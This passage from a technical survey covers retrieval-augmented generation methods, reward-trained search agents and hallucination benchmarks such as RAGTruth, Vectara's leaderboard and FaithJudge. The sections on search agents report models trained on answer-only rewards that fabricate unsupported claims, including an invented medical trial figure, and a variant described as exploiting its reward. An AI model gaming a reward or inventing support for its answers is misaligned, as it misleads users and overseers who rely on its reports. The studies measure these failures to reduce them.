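Self-RAG needs a language model trained to emit reflection tokens. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a separate small model to grade the passages before the language model receives them. The language model stays unchanged, so the method also works with closed commercial models. However, it does not check the answer. Later systems check the answer as well, or reward supported answers during training.

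### A grader for the passages

The grader is a version of T5, an older Google language model, with 0.77 billion parameters, about a ninth the size of Self-RAG's critic. Yan and colleagues trained it on PopQA, where each question comes with the title of its subject's Wikipedia page. They used passages from that page as good examples and other search results as bad ones. The grader scores each passage from −1 to 1, and the system proceeds as follows:

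1. The retriever finds about ten passages, and the grader scores each one against the question.
2. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold (0.59 for PopQA), the grade for the whole search is "correct". The system then refines the passages. It splits them into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip, drops the irrelevant ones and joins the rest in order.
3. If every passage scores below a lower threshold (−0.99), the grade is "incorrect". The system discards them all and searches the web, using keywords that ChatGPT writes from the question. It prefers sites such as Wikipedia and refines the pages in the same way.
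4. In all other cases the grade is "ambiguous", and the system combines the refined passages with refined web pages.
5. The language model writes an answer from the resulting text.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models from 2023, so the scores are out of date. The first four rows give scores for the model that Asai and colleagues trained for Self-RAG, and the last three give scores for Llama 2 without that training.

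| Language model | Method | PopQA | Biographies | PubHealth | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 7B | Plain RAG | 52.8 | 59.2 | 39.0 | 53.2 |
| Self-RAG 7B | Corrective RAG | 59.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Self-RAG 7B | Self-RAG | 54.9 | 81.2 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| Self-RAG 7B | Both combined | 61.8 | 86.2 | 74.8 | 67.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Plain RAG | 50.5 | 44.9 | 48.9 | 43.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Corrective RAG | 54.9 | 47.7 | 59.5 | 53.7 |
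| Llama 2 7B | Self-RAG | 29.0 | 32.2 | 0.7 | 23.9 |

Using Self-RAG's own model, Corrective RAG beat Self-RAG on three tests but scored seven points lower on biographies, the only test of long answers. This is unsurprising, because Self-RAG rates each sentence for support, while Corrective RAG lets the model add claims from memory. Combining the two methods gave the highest biography score, but part of that gain may come from the scoring method, since FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia and Corrective RAG's web search favours Wikipedia pages.

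Self-RAG scored 0.7% on PubHealth with ordinary Llama 2. Guessing true or false would get about half of the claims right, so the score looks like a formatting failure. Llama 2 had never learned to produce Self-RAG's reflection tokens, and most of its output was probably unusable.

Tests by Yan and colleagues suggest that most of the gains came from refining the text, though they credit their correction mechanism as a whole. Merging one of the three grades into another lowered PopQA accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Passing on the text unrefined lowered it from 59.8% to 54.2%, close to the 53.8% plain RAG reached when it always received web results too.

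The small T5 grader also judged the quality of a search much more accurately than ChatGPT, at 84.3% against ChatGPT's 58.0% to 64.7%, depending on the prompt it was given. But T5 had trained on questions of the same kind, and newer models may well do better than the ChatGPT of that time.

*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) kept the original grader but replaced Llama 2 with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The system scored 54.4% on PopQA, against 51.4% for plain RAG, and its accuracy varied widely with the grade.

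| Grade | Share of questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.4% | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 27.4% | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 18.2% | 36.1% |

These figures come from a run without web search. When the grader rejected every passage, the model apparently answered from memory alone, so the 36.1% are correct answers without support from any retrieved passage.

Yalavarthi analysed nine pairs of questions and passages to find out which words influenced the grades. Matching names had the most influence. A passage with the right answer to "Who directed Titanic?" got a low score, probably because the training questions rarely involved film titles. On the science questions in ARC, which seldom name a person, the grader returned "ambiguous" 88.3% of the time.

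The results for questions about people's religion are more worrying. The grader most often rated these searches "correct", but only 5.0% of the answers were right. The passages were probably about the right person without mentioning a religion, which Joren and colleagues would call relevant but insufficient. The grader had learned from page titles, which show what a passage is about but not whether it contains the answer.

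### Who should check the answer

An answer can be checked by the model that wrote it, an entailment classifier, or a second language model. *Self-MedRAG* (Ryan, Gumilang and colleagues, 2026) compared the last two on medical questions. The language model DeepSeek writes an answer and a rationale. The checker compares each statement in the rationale with every retrieved passage and counts it as supported if the entailment confidence for any passage exceeds 0.5. If at least 70% of the statements are supported, the system returns the answer. Otherwise it adds the unsupported statements to the search query and tries again.

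| Checker | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| None, one search | 69.1% | 80.0% |
| RoBERTa, an entailment classifier | 79.8% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to act as one | 78.8% | 82.9% |

The classifier did as well as a much larger language model. Its lead of about one point, on 1,000 questions across the two sets, is too small to show that it was better. The improvement over a single search is larger, but no version searched again without a checker, so the improvement may come as much from the extra searches as from the checking.

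Ryan and colleagues conclude that their method reduces unsupported claims, but they report only accuracy and F1, which both measure whether answers are correct. Under the 70% rule, a rationale of ten statements passes even if three are unsupported. Adding unsupported statements to the query is also risky, because if the model has invented a side effect, the next search will look for pages that mention it.

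*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on models judging their own output, although its task is different. A knowledge graph stores facts as links, for instance between a country and its capital. The researchers deleted some links and had a system find the missing ones in Wikipedia text. The system's language model also checked whether the text supported each new link. On one dataset, the system's own model, DeepSeek-V3, judged 33.7% of the added links to be strictly supported. An independent judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted only 14.1%.

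When the roles were reversed, Qwen also gave higher ratings than DeepSeek to the links its own system had added. It did not do this for links from a competing method, even though Qwen had generated those too, possibly because only the first system had already used Qwen's verdicts to decide which links to keep. As when Self-RAG rates its own sentences, the higher ratings may therefore come more from the model repeating its earlier misreadings than from a general preference for its own text.

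The independent judge may also be wrong. Qwen2.5-7B is far smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and the comparison has no human labels to show which model's verdicts were more accurate. Still, a developer who uses one model to filter answers should use a different model to measure how well the filter works.

Self-checking may also do little to improve the output. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026) reports that having a language model reflect on its results changed the process considerably but improved the output only modestly. It cites earlier research in which models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve and sometimes got worse.

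Even a reliable check for support removes true statements. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, 24% to 50% of the rejected links were correct. Accuracy did not detectably fall, because the answers rarely depended on those links. The harm could be greater for medical or legal answers that need every relevant fact.

### Search agents rewarded for correct answers

The systems above follow a fixed procedure for when to search and when to check. In the agents that Mishra and colleagues survey, the model decides this as it reasons. A developer can prompt a model to do this, but *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2* (2025) notes that prompted models can be inconsistent in complex tasks. Many groups have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

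Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, give the model a question and an instruction to reason first. If it lacks some knowledge, it writes a search query between two markers. The program stops the generation, runs the search, inserts the results and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps. Training maximises the average of

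reward − β · (distance from the starting model),

where the reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The second term keeps the model from changing too much. As in Self-RAG, the researchers exclude retrieved text from the training signal.

Search-R1 does well on answer correctness, the measure it is trained on. With the 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B, it answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven test sets, compared with 30.4% for plain RAG. *ReSearch* (2025) and *R1-Searcher* (2025) also train search agents mainly on the outcome, without worked examples of the reasoning.

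A reward based only on the final answer doesn't depend on whether the model used what it retrieved. Suppose the model tries four times to answer when the Tarn Street library opened, and retrieves the right page each time. GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt's reward with the average for all four, which is 0.5 here.

| How the model gets its answer | Answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
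|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the page correctly | 1931 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Ignores the page and remembers correctly | 1931 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Misreads the page | 1913 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ignores the page and remembers wrongly | 1913 | 0 | −0.5 |

Training reinforces a correct answer equally whether the model remembered it or read it in the documents. If the model is more likely to be right from memory than from the documents, relying on memory brings more reward, whether or not the documents support the answer. For obscure facts, reading is normally much more likely to give the right answer, so the same reward teaches the model to read. The risk that the model learns to rely on memory is therefore greatest on subjects it already knows well.

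### A reward for faithful steps

In *Search-R1*, the model writes out its reasoning between reading the documents and answering, so an evaluator can check each step. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures for these checks.

- **Think-Search faithfulness:** the search query follows from a need for information that the preceding reasoning states or implies.
- **Information-Think faithfulness:** the reasoning after a search validly summarises, combines or draws conclusions from the retrieved text.
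- **Think-Answer faithfulness:** the last block of reasoning supports the final answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two. For Think-Answer faithfulness, a program checked whether the answer appeared in the last block of reasoning. The table gives percentages for agents with 7 billion parameters on Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, which often requires several searches.

| Agent | Test set | Correct answers | Think-Search | Information-Think | Think-Answer |
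|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | NQ | 48.0 | 93.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| Search-R1 | HotpotQA | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| ReSearch | NQ | 39.6 | 86.9 | 70.7 | 87.7 |
| ReSearch | HotpotQA | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | NQ | 48.8 | 90.6 | 24.1 | 3.2 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | HotpotQA | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |

The agents mostly searched for what their reasoning called for, but often failed to use what they found. On HotpotQA, more than 40% of the reasoning steps after a search were not properly based on the retrieved text.

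The version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting was slightly more accurate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it. However, it often started another search without discussing the documents it had just received, and kept searching until it ran out of turns.

These measures assess what the model writes, which may differ from what it uses. A model could read a document, omit it from its written reasoning and still answer from it. The Think-Answer measure also gives full credit if the model recalls an answer from memory in its last block of reasoning and then repeats it. Scores also depend on the checker. Search-R1's Think-Answer score on NQ falls from 80.8% to 58.3% when an entailment classifier replaces text matching. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the classifier handles very short answers badly.

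Their training method, VERITAS, adds two of the measures to the reward:

reward = correct answer + 0.05 · Information-Think + 0.02 · Think-Answer.

The researchers left out Think-Search faithfulness because it was already high. Calling Claude for every training step would have been slow and expensive, so they trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to reproduce its Information-Think verdicts. One researcher labelled 100 examples by hand and agreed with the smaller model on 91. During the first pass through the training data, they rewarded the search agent only for correct answers, then phased in the other rewards. The table shows averages over seven test sets.

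| Training | Correct answers | Information-Think | Think-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only (Search-R1) | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| With the Information-Think reward | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| With both faithfulness rewards | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |
| With the Information-Think reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% | not reported |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that faithfulness can improve without reducing accuracy, and both improved compared with Search-R1. Applying the Information-Think reward from the start raised Information-Think faithfulness by a further seven points but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The result was still no less accurate than Search-R1. They describe this version as exploiting the reward, but if its gains are real, it might be the better choice for a system whose readers need to check its reasoning.

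That is uncertain because the same model gave the Information-Think reward during training and the Information-Think scores afterward. The agent may have learned to get high scores from this model, even where its judgments are wrong. The earlier comparison of Search-R1 and ReSearch doesn't have this problem, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't used to train them.

### No credit for an unsupported answer

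The scores for Search-R1 and ReSearch don't show that the reward caused their unfaithful steps, because Zhou and colleagues did not measure the same models before training. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) did measure their model before training. Their agent searches clinical guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and research abstracts, then writes an evidence summary with numbered citations, followed by its answer. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on 38,000 worked examples selected for correct answers and supported claims. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that required either correct answers only or support as well.

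Their main measure is the fabrication rate, the share of claims in the summary that have no citation or that no cited source supports. It is close to one minus citation recall, except that at least one source must support the claim by itself. GPT-5.5 judged the claims on 800 questions.

| System | Correct answers | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 59.4% | 17.7% |
| Self-RAG, retrained on the same model | 67.3% | 12.5% |
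| Search-R1, as released | 72.3% | 25.2% |
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Worked examples, then reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Worked examples, then reward requiring support (MedAgent-R1) | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to search in the same way | 84.3% | 8.8% |

The reward for correct answers raised accuracy by five points and nearly doubled the fabrication rate. Search-R1's high fabrication rate is weaker evidence, because its developers trained it on general questions rather than medical ones.

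One case shows how accuracy scores can miss this. Two agents were asked which drugs to give first to a man with newly diagnosed diabetes who has had a heart attack, and both would get full marks for accuracy. The agent trained on correct answers alone retrieved one guideline and correctly chose metformin with empagliflozin. It then added from memory that drugs of empagliflozin's type had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The actual reduction was 14%, and the 38% was for deaths from cardiovascular causes. The agent trained with the support requirement ran three searches, found the trial and correctly reported the 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

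To prevent this, Chen and colleagues give credit for a correct answer only if every claim in the summary passes a check:

reward = correct · gate + 0.2 · relevance + 0.5 · support − 0.1 · (searches / 8).

An entailment classifier compares each claim with the sources it cites and keeps the highest score. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate is 1 and "support" is the average score. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and "support" is −0.5. "Relevance" is the share of searches that returned related text, and the last term discourages the agent from adding sources just to raise the chance that one will match.

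Suppose an agent makes three claims after three relevant searches, and each supported claim scores 0.9. The reward for correct answers alone and the gated reward would be as follows.

| Answer | Claims supported | Reward for correct answers | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1.61 |
| Correct | 2 of 3 | 1 | −0.09 |
| Wrong | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0.61 |

A wrong answer with supported claims therefore earns more than a correct one with a single unsupported claim. Chen and colleagues found that the bonus for support worked less well without the gate, with a fabrication rate of 12.8%. VERITAS also adds a bonus without a gate, so a correct answer from memory still earns most of the possible reward.

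The evaluation is more independent than the one for VERITAS, because the reward classifier did not score the results. Two physicians also checked 300 cited claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them. GPT-5.5 was stricter than the physicians when a claim required a small medical inference from the source.

A supported claim can still be post-rationalised, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents depended on their sources. They removed the retrieved text or replaced it with text retrieved for other questions, then measured accuracy again.

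| Training | Normal sources | Sources for other questions | No sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Gated reward | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

The agent rewarded only for correct answers lost just five points when its sources were irrelevant, so it must have answered most questions from memory or by guessing. The gated agent lost nearly 17 points, which is good evidence that it used what it retrieved. But when the search goes wrong, the gated agent gives fewer correct answers than the one that relies on memory. In a clinic it should abstain when this happens, but these tests give no credit for abstaining.

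Chen and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model and got almost the same pattern. Fabrication rates were 15.2% after worked examples, 30.5% with the reward for correct answers and 4.3% with the gate. They didn't train a larger model, so the size of the effect in the leading models of 2026 is unknown.

### Reflection tokens in 2026

For their comparison, Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to emit Self-RAG's reflection tokens, using the original general-purpose data. Its fabrication rate was 12.5%, compared with 17.7% for plain RAG and 16.5% for the agent trained on medical examples without tokens, so the tokens evidently still help a newer model. MedAgent-R1's rate was much lower, at 4.7%, but its medical training targeted the property that the test measures.

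Other work from 2026 suggests that the tokens are now mostly taught as a textbook method and used as a baseline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches all four, alongside Corrective RAG. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) compares its own method with the original Llama 2 version. *ALIoTh* (2026), a paper on security testing, uses the name "Self-RAG" for a series of questions about a finished draft, such as whether a retrieved document adequately supports it. Corrective RAG has changed in a similar way. LlamaIndex's *Corrective RAG Workflow*, a recipe from a company that makes software for building such systems, replaces the trained T5 grader with a prompt to GPT-4.

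These few examples can't show how common each approach is, but developers have a practical reason to move away from reflection tokens. Each new base model must be trained to use them, whereas a developer can give a prompt to any model, including a closed one. The search agents still use markers to trigger a search, as Self-RAG does with its Retrieve token. Self-MedRAG uses a separate checker to judge whether claims are supported, while VERITAS and MedAgent-R1 make that judgement part of the training reward. MedAgent-R1 runs no checker when it answers, so its readers get citations but aren't told whether each claim is supported.

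## Measuring unsupported statements: RAGTruth, Vectara and FACTS Grounding

Self-MedRAG, VERITAS and MedAgent-R1 all depend on a program that checks whether a source supports a claim. Measuring how often such programs are wrong requires a large number of hand-labeled answers, which RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ provide. Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding use automatic judges to compare models. All four give the model a document, so they test only whether its answer is faithful to that document, not the quality of the search or the truth of the document.

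### Human labels in RAGTruth

For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 responses from six models released in 2023 and paid annotators to mark every span of text that the source didn't support. The models used three retrieved passages to answer each of 989 everyday questions, summarised 943 news articles, and wrote overviews of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues. They based each overview on up to three customer reviews and data fields such as parking, Wi-Fi and outdoor seating.

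The annotators sorted the spans into four types. The invented examples below assume a page that reads "The Tarn Street library opened in 1931. Some members have asked for longer Saturday hours."

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The text plainly contradicts the source | "The library opened in 1913." |
| Subtle conflict | A change of wording alters the meaning | "Members have demanded longer Saturday hours." |
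| Evident baseless information | The text adds a detail that the source lacks | "Ada Renn designed the building." |
| Subtle baseless information | The text adds an inference or a sentiment | "Members are fond of the library." |

Evident and subtle hallucinations can be hard to tell apart. In one case, a passage recommended 3D ultrasound scans between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and gave weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. The model recommended weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". The annotators called this an evident conflict, although a hurried reader could easily miss it.

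Two people labelled each answer, and a third reviewed it if their labels differed considerably. The two labellers agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained any unsupported text, but only 78.8% of the time on which spans were unsupported.

Two of the labelling rules raise the count of hallucinations. Niu and colleagues count unsupported statements even if they may be true, but tag them so that other researchers can leave them out. They also count it as baseless information when a model treats an empty data field as a "no", for example by writing that a restaurant has no Wi-Fi when the Wi-Fi field is blank. They tag these statements too.

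The table gives the share of each model's answers that contained at least one unsupported span, worked out from the published counts.

| Model | Questions | Overviews from data | News summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 28.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% | 56.6% |
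| Llama 2 7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 61.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% | 65.9% |

These rates are out of date, but they show how much a rate depends on the task. GPT-4 hallucinated in one in twenty answers when it worked from passages and in more than one in four when it worked from data fields. Niu and colleagues name GPT-4 as the model that hallucinated least, which is true by the number of hallucinated spans (485, against 533 for GPT-3.5) but not by the number of affected answers (406, against 401).

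Baseless additions were much more common than contradictions, especially in answers to questions. Longer responses tended to contain more unsupported spans, and in question answering and summarization these spans appeared more often towards the end.

### How well detectors find the errors

Niu and colleagues then tested how well automatic detectors could reproduce the human labels. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. F1 combines them:

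F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

For spans, the same measures count characters of text.

| Detector | Precision, answers | Recall, answers | F1, answers | Precision, spans | Recall, spans | F1, spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 37.1 | 92.3 | 52.9 | 7.8 | 35.3 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 46.9 | 97.9 | 63.4 | 18.4 | 60.9 | 28.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 76.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 | 55.6 | 50.2 | 52.7 |

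GPT-4 Turbo flagged nearly every hallucinated answer, but more than half of the answers it flagged contained no hallucination. When it had to mark the unsupported words, over four-fifths of the text it marked was supported. The much smaller Llama model did better after training on the rest of RAGTruth, though it had the advantage of training on answers from the same three tasks and six models as the test answers. It still missed half of the unsupported text.

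A detector this imperfect can still help choose between answers. Niu and colleagues took the answers of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to 450 test inputs. Picking one of the two at random gave an answer containing a hallucination 52.4% of the time, and picking the one with fewer flagged spans lowered this to 41.1%. Accepting only answers with no flagged spans lowered it to 19.3%, but for 122 inputs neither answer qualified. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, nearly every input had an answer with no flagged spans, and accepting only those answers cut the rate from 9.8% to 4.8%.

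RAGTruth's documents are short, and the passages for its questions never exceed about 2,800 characters. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+, a benchmark whose documents average 9,300 characters and reach 94,000. It has 3,224 labelled answers from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model from 2024 that the researchers could not name for legal reasons. About 35% of the answers contain a hallucination, but this rate isn't typical because the researchers chose questions on which the commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer.

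People also struggle with long documents. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels for each sentence and used the majority label.

The best detector on TRIVIA+ was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt and no training, at an F1 of 0.694. It flagged 82% of the hallucinated answers, and 60% of its flags were right. A detector that flagged every answer would score about 0.52 if roughly a third of them were hallucinated. A Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels scored 0.663, so training no longer gave the advantage it had on RAGTruth. Adding examples to Claude's prompt or rewriting it with an automatic tool didn't help.

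All the detectors did worse on long documents. Claude's F1 was 0.72 for documents of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.62 for longer ones, while the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.70 to 0.50. Part of the drop may come from differences in how many answers in each group are hallucinated, which also affects F1. The longer group starts at 5,000 characters, or only about 800 words, which is short for a contract or a medical guideline. ReDeEP, which uses the model's internal values, could not process 14% to 22% of the answers because their documents were too long.

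Some benchmarks avoid the cost of annotation by instructing a model to write false answers, but these are far too easy to detect. On HaluEval, one such benchmark, the fine-tuned detector scored 0.996, compared with less than 0.7 on hallucinations that models had produced without being told to. A vendor that reports near-perfect detection may therefore have tested its detector on errors that a model was told to write.

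Chen and colleagues also tested how wrong labels affect the scores. They replaced the human test labels with verdicts from a language model, apparently Claude itself, that matched the human labels only 75% of the time. The score of a Claude detector with a few examples in its prompt rose from 0.692 to 0.929, because the detector and the labelling model produced the same errors and each shared error counted as correct. Flipping 15% of the labels at random instead lowered scores to about 0.61.

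Wrong labels in training did less damage. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on where the errors came from. Random label flips in training did as much harm as systematic errors, although the paper's introduction singles out systematic errors as the serious problem.

The detectors in these tests run on models from 2024 or earlier, so detectors built on newer models may well do better. But detectors have improved only modestly since RAGTruth, and the tests give no reason to treat an automatic verdict as equivalent to a human one.

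### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

If a judge's error rates are known, one can work out what they do to a published figure. Let p be the true share of hallucinated answers and q the share that the judge flags. The judge's sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, which is another name for recall. Its specificity is the share of faithful answers that it passes. Some flags are correct and others are false alarms, so

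q = sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of a model's answers as hallucinated, the true hallucination rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 67 are hallucinated, and the judge flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 faithful answers, so nearly half of the answers it flags are faithful.

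The result depends heavily on specificity, because most answers are faithful and even a small false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. The same 10% would mean no hallucinations if specificity were 0.90, but a hallucination rate of about 15% if specificity were 0.99 and sensitivity 0.60.

If the judge makes the same errors on every model's answers, the correction changes the rates but not the ranking. If the judge is more lenient towards some models than others, the ranking can change too. The formula also assumes that the judge errs as often on the benchmark as in the test that measured its errors, which is often false.

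### Vectara's leaderboard

The best-known hallucination rates come from a leaderboard run since 2023 by Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval and hallucination detection. Each model is asked to summarise each article in a set, using only what that article contains. A classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), compares each summary with its article and scores it from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

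In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed Gemini 2.0 Flash with a hallucination rate of 0.7% and no refusals. Later that year, the leading models' scores were close together, and Vectara introduced a harder test in November.

| | Original dataset | Dataset of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | About 1,000 | More than 7,700 |
| Length | Median of about 217 words | Up to 32,000 tokens |
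| Content | Mostly news and Wikipedia | Ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and technology |
| Difficulty | Mostly simple | About half complex, such as a chip's reference manual |
| Examples of rates | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 3.3%; Gemini 3 Pro, 13.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had hallucination rates above 10% on the new set. Hallucinations were more common with long or complex articles.

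The rates of under 1% and over 10% come from different tests, so the increase doesn't mean that models got worse. Vectara replaced the articles and rewrote the prompt, which now forbids inference, limits the summary to a fifth of the article's length and gives the model a set sentence for declining. The classifier seems to have changed too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025) describes the original leaderboard as using the open version of HHEM, whereas the new one uses the commercial version. The two rates alone don't show how much each change contributed.

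The models with hallucination rates above 10% are mostly ones that reason at length before they answer, and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest reasoners available, didn't make the top 25. Vectara doesn't explain why. Reasoning models may add their own conclusions to the summary, which the prompt forbids, or they may write fuller summaries, with more claims that could be unsupported. General ability is a poor guide to faithfulness here, and a small, cheap model may be the better choice for summarising documents.

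Vectara also reports an answer rate, the share of articles that the model summarised. The hallucination rate excludes refusals, so a model can lower it by declining the hardest articles. For example, if a model would hallucinate on 100 of 1,000 articles but declines 50 of those 100, its hallucination rate falls from 10% to 5.3% (50 of 950). Its answer rate is still 95%, the minimum for Vectara's top-25 chart. Differences of a few points in hallucination rate therefore mean little unless the models' answer rates are close. Declining isn't necessarily a fault, since the prompt instructs models to decline when the text is unreadable or insufficient.

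The classifier itself is a larger source of doubt. In its announcement of *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara describes the model as better than GPT-4 at detecting hallucinations. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, tested the open version on four sets of human labels. They used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which random guessing scores 50%. HHEM averaged 65.8% when it judged whole summaries, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4o with its best prompt. It scored only 52.6% on one set, FaithBench, but that test is partly unfair because its articles were chosen for disagreement among HHEM and other detectors. HHEM is far smaller than GPT-4o, so it is much cheaper to run on thousands of summaries. The commercial version may be more accurate than the open one.

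The old 0.7% rate implies that HHEM's specificity on those summaries was at least 99.3%, because a judge that is better than chance flags at least as large a share of answers as its false-alarm rate. If its balanced accuracy was still about 66%, it would have caught only about one in three hallucinations, and the true rate could have been as high as 2%. This estimate is rough because the accuracy figure comes from other texts, but it suggests that a very low rate may partly reflect hallucinations the classifier missed.

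Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. Its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending its own hallucination detector and correction tool, and high rates make both look more necessary. Keeping the articles private stops developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the rates. This doesn't make the rates wrong, but they are best read as a comparison of models on one company's test. The November 2025 figures are also now a year old.

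### FaithJudge: giving the judge worked examples

Tamber and colleagues developed a different kind of judge, FaithJudge, to address HHEM's weaknesses. It uses FaithBench, which contains 75 articles, each with human-labeled summaries by ten models. To judge a new summary, FaithJudge gives a language model the other summaries of the same article, with the annotators' notes on what was wrong in each. Models often make similar mistakes on the same text, so the notes help the judge find likely errors in the new summary.

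To test the method, the researchers hid the labels of one summary at a time and had the judge assess it using the other nine annotated summaries as examples. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% at best without the annotated examples. A majority vote among several judges did no better than o3-mini alone.

The annotators had sorted the summaries into four groups, and the judge's verdicts differed sharply between them.

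| Human label | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: consistent | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted (contradicted or unsupported) | 322 | 74 | 81% |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 | 57% |
| Benign (true, but not in the article) | 34 | 50 | 40% |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 | 13% |

The 84.0% figure uses only the unwanted and consistent groups. The strict definition also counts the benign cases, which lowers the judge's sensitivity from 81% to 74%. FaithJudge evidently flags fewer true additions than a legal or medical reader might want.

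The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates on this judge's leaderboard from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B, with GPT-4o at 15.9%. These are far above the old HHEM rates, but they were measured on different texts, which include RAGTruth's questions and restaurant data.

The error rates in the table can't be used to correct these hallucination rates. A judge that flags 13% of consistent summaries should flag at least 13% of any model's answers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is at 6.3%, so the correction would give it a negative hallucination rate. The likely reason is that FaithBench consists of articles that are hard for detectors, so the judge raises more false alarms there than on ordinary material. Correcting a rate properly requires measuring the judge's errors on a sample from the benchmark that produced the rate.

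FaithJudge also works only for articles that people have already annotated. So it can compare new models on a fixed set of texts, but it can't check the answers of a system in daily use, where every question comes with new documents.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding in December 2024 to test longer answers to more varied requests. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 examples, 860 public and 859 private. Each has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (about 2,500 on average), a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. People wrote the requests, one of which was to summarise three kinds of complication from a study of pregnancies in older women. The researchers left out requests that need mathematics, expert knowledge or complex reasoning.

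An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so the score is an answer-level rate.

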